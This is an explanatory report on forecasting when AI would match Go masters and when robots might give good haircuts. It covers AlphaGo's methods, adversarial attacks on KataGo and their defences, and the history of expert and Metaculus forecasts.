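# Forecasting when AI matches Go masters and when robots give good haircuts

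## The two milestones and what would count as reaching them

Go is a two-player board game invented in China more than 2,500 years ago. Computers played it badly for decades, until DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat leading professionals in matches in 2016 and 2017. No published evaluation appears to show a robot giving the kind of good haircut that barbers routinely give. Readers can now check old forecasts about Go against the actual date, but the forecasts about haircuts are still open.

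ABC7 San Francisco's *Here's why an 'old school' San Jose barber is now teaching robots* (2026) shows how open they are. In August 2026, Taiyadi Day, who has cut hair for more than thirty years, was working in a San Jose barbershop with five cameras strapped to his head, chest and wrists so that a robotics company could record how his hands move. He said he didn't know whether a robot could really do it, but he also said it was going to happen.

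Here, a milestone is a stated level of performance whose arrival date someone is forecasting. Its resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether it has been reached. The rules of Go supply most of these conditions, but somebody has to write them for haircuts, and the choice of conditions can change the arrival date by a lot.

### Go and its grades

The board is a grid of 19 by 19 lines with 361 crossings. Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty crossing, where it stays unless captured. A player captures an enemy stone, or a connected group of them, by filling the last empty crossing next to it, and the captured stones come off the board. A player may not recreate the position from before the opponent's last move, since otherwise the two could capture and recapture forever. Each player tries to surround more of the board than the other. Because Black moves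 first, White gets extra points in compensation, commonly including a half point to prevent draws.

Go has few other rules. It is difficult because of its size, with about $2.1 \times 10^{170}$ legal positions and an average game of about 240 moves.

Go has an unusually good system for ranking players. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then move on to the amateur dan grades, which rise from 1 to 7. One grade is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. A 3 dan amateur who gives a 1 dan two stones should therefore win about half the time. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan, on which a step is worth perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone and the whole range only two or three stones. Because this scale stops at 9, the best players are noticeably stronger than an ordinary 9 dan. Grades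 also differ between countries, so one country's 2 kyu may be another's 5 kyu.

Handicaps still help forecasters measure progress in Go. If a program needs four stones to play evenly against a professional, it is about four stones short of professional strength, and its programmers can measure the gap again next year. The rules determine the score at the end of each game, so no judges are needed. Haircuts have no comparable handicap system for measuring how far a robot has to improve.

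### The parts of a robot

A robot barber needs an arm, which is a chain of rigid links with motors at the joints. The arm ends in an end effector, the tool or hand that does the work, such as a bolted-on pair of clippers or a gripper that can pick up scissors and a comb. The robot also uses sensors to detect where things are and what it is touching. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, listed cameras, scanning lasers, sonar, infrared proximity sensors and contact sensors among the sensors laboratories had tried by then, and described a research hand with three fingers, each with three controlled joints.

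The policy links the sensors to the motors. It is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a system observes into its next action. Go programs have policies too, but a Go policy observes the whole board without error and picks one of at most 361 points or a pass. A haircutting policy gets imperfect images of a head and hair that both move, and it has to control several joints at once and keep correcting them as the blade travels.

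Dexterity is skilled control of objects and tools by hand or gripper, including control of force. The haircutting policy needs it, but the Go policy doesn't. AlphaGo had no dexterity, and a person placed its stones on the board.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had noticed this imbalance long before. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was hard, and perhaps impossible, to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. Three years later, he used chess as an example. His university had produced two computers that played at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but the only robots available for moving the pieces were complicated and unreliable.

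His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been getting better at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and every human inherits these abilities, so nobody is impressed by them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. People are bad at it in absolute terms, but they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers came along.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox is not a law. If it were, it would settle the order of the two milestones and make the haircut look very far off. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks, score each for how hard it is for people and for AI, and plot the two scores against each other. Many tasks are easy for both (playing tic-tac-toe, measuring an image's brightness)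 and many are hard for both (predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts), but researchers find neither group interesting. Leaving out both groups makes the remaining tasks fit the pattern Moravec described, whatever the full plot looks like.

The complaint is older than Moravec's book. Newell (1982), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, called it a myth that higher reasoning was easy to automate and that recognition was the hard and fundamental part. He traced the myth to a division of labour in the 1950s and 1960s. One camp modelled intelligence with continuous quantities and worked on recognising letters, speech and pictures, while the other wrote symbolic programs and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. The myth grew out of the second camp's view that the first camp's tasks were intellectually shallow.

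A more careful version of the paradox survives most of this criticism. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, claims only that difficulty for humans correlates weakly, at best, with difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at outlining the cats in a photograph. Narayanan's full plot, with all four corners occupied, could easily show a weak correlation too, so the two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. On either account, an ordinary person's ability to learn to cut hair is very weak evidence about when a robot will learn.

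Go is an awkward case for the strong version of the paradox. It requires only abstract reasoning, with no perception or movement, yet computers didn't master it until nearly two decades after one beat the world chess champion. AI as Normal Technology also warns against using the paradox to assume that perception and movement will stay hard for machines. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard task until around 2012 and 2013, when deep learning on graphics processors sharply improved object recognition. Narayanan doesn't predict a breakthrough in robotics, but he thinks one could be just as abrupt, and the paradox doesn't rule it out.

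### How wording moves a date

The Go milestone, "a computer beats a top professional," could mean winning one game or winning a match, and the choice can determine whether a program has reached it. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of winning each game against the champion, independent of the other games. Over five games, its chance of winning at least once is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, but its chance of winning a best-of-five match is about 6%.

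What counts as matching Go masters also depends on the opponent, the hardware and the thinking time. A 1 dan professional and the world's best player are both professionals, but at least two or three stones separate them. A program may play at champion level on a large cluster well before anyone can run an equally strong one on a laptop. Professional games can last anywhere from an hour to more than six, and fast games test players differently from slow ones. A forecaster who left all of this unstated in 2010 could have been thinking of events several years apart.

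Haircuts leave much more room for disagreement, starting with who judges them. A customer may leave happy with a cut that a barber would call uneven. Photographs help only if they show the back of the head as well as the front. A fair test might have customers rate their own cuts and working barbers inspect the results without knowing which ones a robot did.

The haircut milestone also leaves open which types of hair the robot must handle. In *Arriva il robot IA che fa il barbiere*, the Italian outlet Libero describes a Chinese robot barber shown in a broadcaster's video. It reports that the makers have so far developed the robot only for men, and that it works only on dry hair because water changes the hair's weight and shape and upsets the calculations. Such a robot might be excellent within those limits, but whoever wrote "a robot gives a good haircut" would have to decide whether the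 limits disqualify it. The same goes for a robot that can cut straight hair but not tight curls.

Time and price limits are easier to state, though people forget to include them. Day takes 45 minutes to an hour per client, according to ABC7 San Francisco. A robot may be able to give a mannequin the same haircut in four hours, but few customers would sit that long.

The attendant is the condition I would expect forecasters to skip, and it could matter most.

 

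Libero complains that no technician would be on hand to free a customer if the blades jammed in their hair. So running without an attendant is impressive only if the machine is also safe without one. Go offers little guidance on how to treat human help. A comment under the post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* observes that the best Go player was always either a human or a neural network, and that any period in which the two together were best was too short to measure. Barbering could easily have a long mixed period, with a machine doing the sides and a person finishing the rest, and whether that counts depends entirely on how the milestone is worded.

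Finally, the criteria need to say what evidence is acceptable, because video isn't enough. Sellers (2025) debunked one clip in *Facebook Video Purporting To Show Robot Cutting Elon Musk’s Hair Is AI-Generated*, and NewsX's *Viral AI haircut video goes viral but it's not what you think* describes another AI-generated clip, this one of an automatic haircut machine. Written reports can be weak evidence too. Vending Times' *China cities rolling out automated barbers* (2026) describes robot kiosks across China, but its source is a Pakistani news site, and a claim that a machine is precise to the millimetre doesn't show whether the haircut is good. Better evidence would be a record of consecutive customers at a known place, including the failures.

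### A model definition

Luke Muehlhauser faced the same problem on a larger scale in a study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, which he last revised in 2016. He wanted to forecast machines that can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person, and he turned that loose idea into four conditions. The machine must:

- cover 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists;
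- perform at least as well as the median-skilled person whom someone pays to do the job;
- need no more than six months of training;
- cost no more than 10,000 times what that person costs.

He then showed how the numbers depend on the purpose. Someone interested in the job market might ask for 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and the same cost as a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might choose a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask for the 90th percentile of skill after one month, at any price. He found that forecasters rarely specify which of these things their published forecasts are about, so it is hard to know how to combine the forecasts.

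The definition carries over well to a single trade. "Median paid barber" is a far better standard than "good" because it names a group whose work anyone can observe. The cost limit also matters a lot. If a haircut costs 30 dollars, a cap of 10,000 times human cost allows a robot haircut at 300,000 dollars, which a laboratory demonstration could meet, while a cap at human cost requires a business that can do it for 30 dollars. But a machine could meet the first condition by covering 95% of occupations, with barbering in the other 5%, so a forecast of human-level AI in this sense isn't necessarily a forecast of robot barbers.

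Muehlhauser also prefers to ask what a machine can do and leave open how it does it, partly because the economic incentives are stronger for the capability than for any particular design. For haircuts, a helmet full of small clippers would count just as much as a humanoid with scissors.

### A four-step ladder for haircuts

The following ladder is this report's own. It splits "a robot haircut" into four milestones of increasing difficulty:

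1. One clipper length all over.
2. Several clipper lengths, blended into each other so that no line shows.
3. A scissors-and-comb cut of one requested style.
4. Any ordinary request, at the standard of a median paid barber, with no attendant.

Steps 1 to 3 allow an attendant and let the builders choose which kinds of hair the robot cuts, as long as they state their choice. Step 4 allows no attendant and requires the robot to cut any customer's hair in roughly the time a barber would take. The steps set no limit on price, so a robot could reach step 4 at 3,000 dollars a cut, and a forecast about barbers' jobs would have to add a condition on cost.

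Some feats don't match any of the steps. *Robotics' razor's edge is finally cutting into the real world* (Hsu, 2026) reports that a startup used its keynote at a robotics conference in Vienna to show an arm slowly shaving its founder's face. This is evidence about holding a blade against skin, and forecasts of step 1 should take it into account. But a shave removes all the hair, so it involves no choice of length and no blending, and it barely changes the forecasts for steps 2 to 4.

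## How Go programs came to beat the best players

Chess programs became superhuman by looking ahead. They use minimax search, which tries the possible continuations, assumes that each side will play its best move, and chooses the move that leads to the best position the program can force. Programs cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so they stop after a certain number of moves and score the position with a formula. In chess, even a crude formula helps, because a player who is a queen ahead is usually winning.

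This didn't work in Go, partly because there are too many moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives the number of legal moves per turn as about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means checking about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. But no computer can search chess to the end either, so the number of moves can't be the whole explanation.

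The bigger problem was scoring positions. Go stones are all alike, and counting them is nearly useless in the middle of a game. A position's value depends on which groups of stones will survive, and that can depend on a fight that hasn't started yet. Nobody found a formula that captured this well. GnuGo, which used the older search methods, reached only about 5 kyu on the KGS Go Server, a website where people and programs play each other.

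### Scoring a position by playing it out

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, gets around the missing formula. Any Go position can be played to the end, and a finished game has a definite winner. So the program plays many quick games from the current position and counts who wins. It also keeps a tree of the positions it has examined, with a record of visits and wins for each move, and repeats four steps:

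1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
2. **Expansion.** It adds a new position to the tree there.
3. **Simulation.** It plays the rest of the game very quickly, with random or nearly random moves, and sees who won. This quick game is called a rollout.
4. **Back-up.** It goes back up the path it took and updates the record of every move on it.

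After thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

"Most promising" in the first step needs a definition. If the program always followed the move with the best record so far, it could abandon a good move after one unlucky rollout. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the standard solution in 2006, a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At each position, the program picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

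$$\frac{w_a}{n_a} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the program has tried the move, $w_a$ is how many of those tries ended in a win for the player making it, $N$ is the total number of tries from this position, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. The first term is the move's win rate, and the second is a bonus for moves the program has tried too rarely to judge.

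Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position with two possible moves, and $c = 1$. It has tried move A 80 times and won 48, a win rate of 0.60. It has tried move B 20 times and won 10, a win rate of 0.50. The bonus is 0.24 for A and 0.48 for B, so A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.98. The program tries B next, even though A has the higher win rate. If B then loses five times in a row, its score drops to 0.83 and the program goes back to A.

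This procedure converges on perfect play with unlimited simulations, but with five seconds it depends heavily on the rollouts, which are often misleading. For example, a threat with only one good answer looks excellent if the simulated opponent moves at random and usually misses that answer. Programmers improved their programs by teaching them to favour moves like those of human experts. By 2015, the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on KGS, a strong amateur level.

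### What the two networks added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two deep neural networks.

The policy network reduced the number of moves to consider. It took the board as a 19 by 19 image and gave a probability for each legal move. DeepMind first trained it to predict human moves, using 28.4 million positions from games by 6 to 9 dan players on KGS. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). On positions kept out of training, the network picked the human's move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system.

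DeepMind then made a copy of this network and improved it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself in a day. After each batch of games, the training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, a 2 dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

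AlphaGo's search, which needs alternatives to compare, worked better with the original network than with the improved copy. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of good moves, while the improved copy had concentrated on a single best one.

The improved copy was still useful for training the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position without playing the game out. DeepMind first trained the value network on the human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games and did badly on new ones (a mean squared error of 0.37, against 0.19 on the training data). The team therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. This made the errors almost equal, at 0.234 on new games and 0.226 on the training data. A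 single evaluation by the value network was then nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the improved policy network, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaGo scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout. It also replaced the UCT bonus with

$$c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

where $P_a$ is the policy network's probability for the move and $c$ was 5. AlphaGo counted a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so in the earlier example A's average would be 0.2 and B's would be 0. If the policy network gave A a probability of 30% and B only 2%, their totals would be 0.39 and 0.05. UCT would spend its next simulation on B, while AlphaGo would stay with A. Over 250 legal moves, this saves an enormous amount of work.

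DeepMind measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing or replacing it. On the Elo scale, a gap of 230 points means that the stronger player wins about 79% of games, and corresponds to roughly one amateur dan. The full single-machine program had a rating of 2,890. Replacing the policy network with simple pattern matching lowered the rating by 813 points, removing the rollouts lowered it by 713, and removing the value network lowered it by 474. The policy network playing alone, without search, had a rating of 1,517. No single part accounts for AlphaGo's strength, and the rollouts, an older technique, still contributed a lot to it.

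### Strength and hardware in 2015

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between programs, with about five seconds per move for most of them:

| Program | Hardware | Elo | Best KGS rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3,140 | none |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 2,890 | none |
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,929 | 6 dan |
| Zen | 8 CPUs | 1,888 | 6 dan |
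| Pachi | 16 CPUs | 1,298 | 2 dan |
| Fuego | 16 CPUs | 1,148 | none |
| GnuGo | 1 CPU | 431 | 5 kyu |

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other Go programs. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen.

Most of AlphaGo's gain over Crazy Stone came from its neural networks rather than from Google's computers. In the table, single-machine AlphaGo is 961 points above Crazy Stone. Going from one machine to many multiplied the hardware by more than twenty and added 250 points, about one dan. The single machine's eight GPUs explain some of the 961-point gap, because they made large networks fast enough to use during a game.

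### The matches

In October 2015, the many-machine version played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, and won the formal match 5–0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and many had thought it was at least ten years away. The two also played five informal games with less thinking time, and Fan won two of those.

Fan was far from the world's best. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Five games are a small sample, though. A player exactly as strong as Lee would win at least four of the five about 19% of the time.

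Stronger evidence came in January 2017, when a newer version called AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, and won all three games, according to course notes from the University of Alberta.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program as using no human games, no rollouts and almost no hand-designed inputs. A single network replaced the earlier two and output both the move probabilities $p$ and a predicted result $v$.

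It learned by copying its own search. The network started with random weights. In every position of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 simulations, and the share of visits each move received gave a new set of probabilities, $\pi$. Because the search had looked ahead, $\pi$ was usually better than the network's first guess. After the game, training adjusted the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p$$

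plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part shrinks as the predicted result gets closer to the actual result $z$, and the second as the network's probabilities get closer to those of the search. The better network then made the next search stronger, which gave it better probabilities to copy.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Lee match, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while the older version used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Without search, this network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the program that had beaten Fan Hui using many machines.

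DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. So the human games were a useful shortcut in 2015, but not necessary.

The 89–11 result also helps date the milestone. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that winning three games against Ke doesn't prove AlphaGo was better than him. She treats AlphaGo Zero's opponent in the 100-game match as the version that played Ke. If that version would have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, AlphaGo Zero should beat him more than half the time, so 2017 is a reasonable date for top human-level play. Her argument assumes that strength lies on a single scale, so that results against one opponent predict results against another. This is usually safe to assume in Go, but it can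 fail badly.

### Why Go suited this kind of learning

Four properties of Go made all this possible:

- **Exact rules.** The program can work out precisely what any move does to the board, so a simulated game is the same thing as a real one.
- **An undisputed score.** A few lines of code can decide who won. DeepMind did have to choose the right version of the rules, because human players normally agree between themselves which stones are dead at the end. In training, AlphaGo Zero used Tromp–Taylor scoring, which counts the board mechanically.
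- **Fast, nearly free self-play.** The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, or about 19 per second. The opponent was always available and always about as strong as the learner.
- **No physical wear.** A terrible move breaks nothing, and the next game can start immediately from a perfectly empty board.

Each property is more useful because of the others. Millions of games would be little use if a person had to judge each one, and an automatic score would help less if every game took an hour and wore out a motor. Haircutting has none of the four properties in a similar form; for example, hair takes weeks to grow back.

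### What "match" leaves out

A program can beat the best players in ordinary games and still lose to a weak player. AlphaGo's record satisfies any definition of "matching Go masters" based on results against professionals. A stricter definition would also require that the program have no glaring weakness that a master lacks, and AlphaGo's successors have not met this definition.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so most of the evidence comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which uses the same general method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed while the adversary played it repeatedly and learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to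 the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo's search was turned off. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's stray stones still kept KataGo's territory from counting under Tromp–Taylor scoring. This was arguably a technicality. The team then barred KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and trained a new adversary.

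The second attack is much harder to dismiss. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, surrounds it, and captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often stays above 99% until a move or so before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which the team estimates makes KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour for each move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

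This adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else. Elo ratings put players on a single scale of strength, so they can't represent a circle like this. Grace's date is probably still right, because the professionals of 2017 weren't playing this way.

People can also use the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, with no computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would essentially never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. The weakness extends beyond open-source programs. Wang and colleagues cite separate work in which an attacker won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, at 800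 simulations per move.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to fix this weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the updated KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

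*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. A new version of the ring attack won 56% of games against the KataGo of May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. The paper also reports an unrelated attack in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

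Their second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the last adversary in the series won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but 4% at 4,096. After the arms race, a new adversary therefore needed more computation to attack KataGo successfully.

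The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. Its developer suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong program that used a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals but lost 78% of its games against a ring attack.

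That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself rarely faces such a strange strategy, so it never has to learn how to respond. If this is right, Go's suitability for self-play, which did most to make superhuman play possible, also left the programs with a weakness that a human beginner could learn to avoid in a few minutes.

It's unclear whether the newest KataGo networks are any safer. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original win rate of over 97% and doesn't report a new defence for Go. Researchers still rely on KataGo's evaluations of ordinary positions. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each part of the board to measure how tense a position is.

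## What forecasters expected of Go and why most expected it later

In 2014, Rémi Coulom and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each thought a computer was about ten years away from beating the best Go players. Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search and written the Go program Crazy Stone, gave his estimate to Wired. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017, so both estimates were seven or eight years too long.

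Coulom's estimate was a personal judgment, but Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, based his on the recent rate of progress. Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games in 2012, and Go programs had been improving by about 1 dan a year. If they continued at that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, gave no date but were confident that programs would eventually play as well as human grandmasters. In 2009, their own program, Fuego, had beaten Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, in an even game on the small 9 by 9 board. On the full board, programs had improved dramatically after programmers adopted Monte Carlo methods around 2005, but progress had slowed in the few years before the article. They planned to keep refining the same method by adding a little knowledge of Go to the random playouts,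 and they didn't mention neural networks.

This helps explain why most forecasters expected AI to match Go masters later than it did. An expert looking at Go programs in 2014 saw, correctly, that progress from their method was slowing.

Some people expected the win sooner. Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee match, collected several of their forecasts. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength to superhuman play in 2015. Michael Bowling, who had developed the program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage at a 2015 conference that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Alex Champandard recalled that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before the essay generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress. Well before DeepMind announced its first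 win, Brundage himself had said publicly that Coulom was too pessimistic.

Brundage argues that nobody had polled experts rigorously, and that claims of a consensus on "a decade away" relied on cherry-picked opinions. That's fair, but his own list has a similar weakness. He compiled it after the Fan Hui result, when forecasts of early success had become worth remembering, and Bowling's forecast was a remark in conversation. Yamashita's forecast deserves more weight because it came from a method that others could repeat.

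Metaculus, a website where users put probabilities on future events, offers a cleaner record because it stores each estimate with its date. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reports that users gave a program a 30% chance of beating a professional before the Fan Hui match and a 90% chance after it. Users were reacting to the news of the match, since AlphaGo had played Fan in October 2015 but DeepMind didn't announce the result until 27 January 2016, in Silver and Hassabis's post *AlphaGo* (2016). The estimate stayed below 100% partly because users disagreed about whether the match was official enough to meet the question's resolution criteria.

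The question seems to have covered only 2016, so an estimate of 30% was less sceptical than it looks. An event with a 30% chance each year is more likely than not to happen within two years. So by the start of 2016, Metaculus users were already far more optimistic than Coulom and Bostrom had been two years earlier. Just before the Lee match, they gave AlphaGo about a 64% chance of winning.

### Extrapolating one stone a year

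Bostrom's own rate of improvement gives a much earlier date if the calculation starts from a handicap game. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that by mid-2014 Crazy Stone had convincingly beaten a top professional who gave it a four-stone head start. At a gain of one stone a year, the program would need no head start by 2018. Zen had already won a four-stone game against Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, in March 2012, and counting from that game gives 2016. Anyone could have done this calculation in 2014 and come within a year or two of the correct date.

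The calculation leaves some things out. The best player in the world might be a stone or two stronger than a top professional. A single win is also weak evidence about the size of the gap. DeepMind equates one amateur dan with 230 Elo points, and by that conversion a program five stones weaker than its opponent would still win about 21% of games with a four-stone handicap. The program also might not keep gaining a stone a year.

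| Starting point | Gap to close | Gain per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stone win in 2014 | 4 stones | 1 stone | 2018 |
| Four-stone win in 2014, with the best player two stones stronger than the loser | 6 stones | 1 stone | 2020 |
| Four-stone win in 2014 | 4 stones | Half a stone | 2022 |
| 6 dan in 2012 | 10 grades | 1 grade | 2022 |

The last row is a guess at how Bostrom reached "about a decade", since he doesn't show his working. It takes one step to go from 6 to 7 dan on the amateur scale and nine more to reach 9 dan on the professional scale, so the climb would take ten years at one grade a year. But professional grades are so close together that those nine steps add up to only about three stones. The total gap in 2012 was therefore about four stones, which gives a date of 2016, or a little later because the best players are stronger than an ordinary 9 dan.

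The row with half a stone a year is closer to what someone in the field might have assumed. Coulom would have seen his own program's progress slow recently, and a forecaster who expected the slowdown to last would have reached roughly his answer.

Most of the difference between 2018 and "about a decade" therefore comes from assuming that each professional grade is a full step and that the slowdown would continue. A forecaster in 2014 could have corrected the first assumption by asking a Go player, but could not have looked up whether the second was true.

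### AlphaGo against the earlier trend

Brundage considered how surprising AlphaGo's lead over other programs was, given what those programs were already doing and how much hardware, data and effort DeepMind used.

Deep learning was already improving other Go programs. One or two people at Facebook built darkfmcts3, which gained two or three dan in a few months to reach a solid 5 dan on KGS. In January 2016, an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because its makers had added neural networks. The best rank held by any program on KGS had risen more slowly for several years, then jumped again in the weeks before DeepMind's announcement. DeepMind's comparison probably left out these latest versions and so slightly overstated AlphaGo's lead.

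Hardware mattered more, and AlphaGo ranged from amateur to professional strength depending on the machines it ran on. DeepMind had tested it on many combinations of processors, with two seconds per move. The weakest combination, with 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, was rated around 2,200. That is only about one dan above Crazy Stone's 1,929, and Brundage thought it might be no better than the newest Zen. The largest combination, with 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, was rated well over 3,000.

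Brundage concluded that AlphaGo's gain on equal hardware was uncertain ("probably some") and much smaller than the headline comparison implied. He is right that the comparison mixes a better method with more hardware, but his figures don't show that Google's huge cluster was decisive. Going from one GPU to eight raised AlphaGo's rating by about 700 points, and the cluster then added only 250. A university laboratory could have afforded eight GPUs in 2015, and Facebook's program used up to 64. Crazy Stone used none, and GPUs would have helped it little because it had no large network to run on them.

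Brundage made a similar adjustment for people and data. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, including researchers who knew both Go and Go programming well, and it trained AlphaGo on a large collection of human games. He proposed keeping separate records for what a small team can do with modest machines and what a large team can do with massive ones. Comparing AlphaGo running on a cluster with Crazy Stone mixes these two categories, which explains some of the apparent breakthrough. He thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the ordinary trend, but he doubted that anyone could say whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort, because so few people were modelling such trends.

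Brundage also made his own forecast. He plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs and extended the line to the equivalent of about five minutes of thinking per move. This gave a rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee's level, without any improvement to the program. DeepMind was also improving it, so he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. The method assumed that extra computation would help as much near the top as it did at lower ratings, and he admitted that it might not. Still, it was a simple calculation from published data, and the next week's games supported his forecast.

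### The dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about whether AlphaGo broke the trend. They were arguing more broadly about whether AI will become powerful gradually or suddenly, and Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo as one example of a sudden jump. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky published the conversation.

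Christiano starts from a graph showing that Go programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The best programs were at 4 to 5 amateur dan in 2012. By his reading of DeepMind's figures, the AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger about four years later, and one of those stones came from more computing power during play. That is almost exactly the old rate. The best humans were only another stone or two stronger, and DeepMind could close that gap with still more computation. On this view, the date at which a program beat the champion needs no special explanation.

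He grants that later progress was faster. AlphaGo Zero kept improving long after passing the best players, and he estimates that it finished about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that is sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of schedule. He subtracts at least two years for hardware, and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences at the top. His final estimate is about ten years ahead, up from five or six at the start of the conversation.

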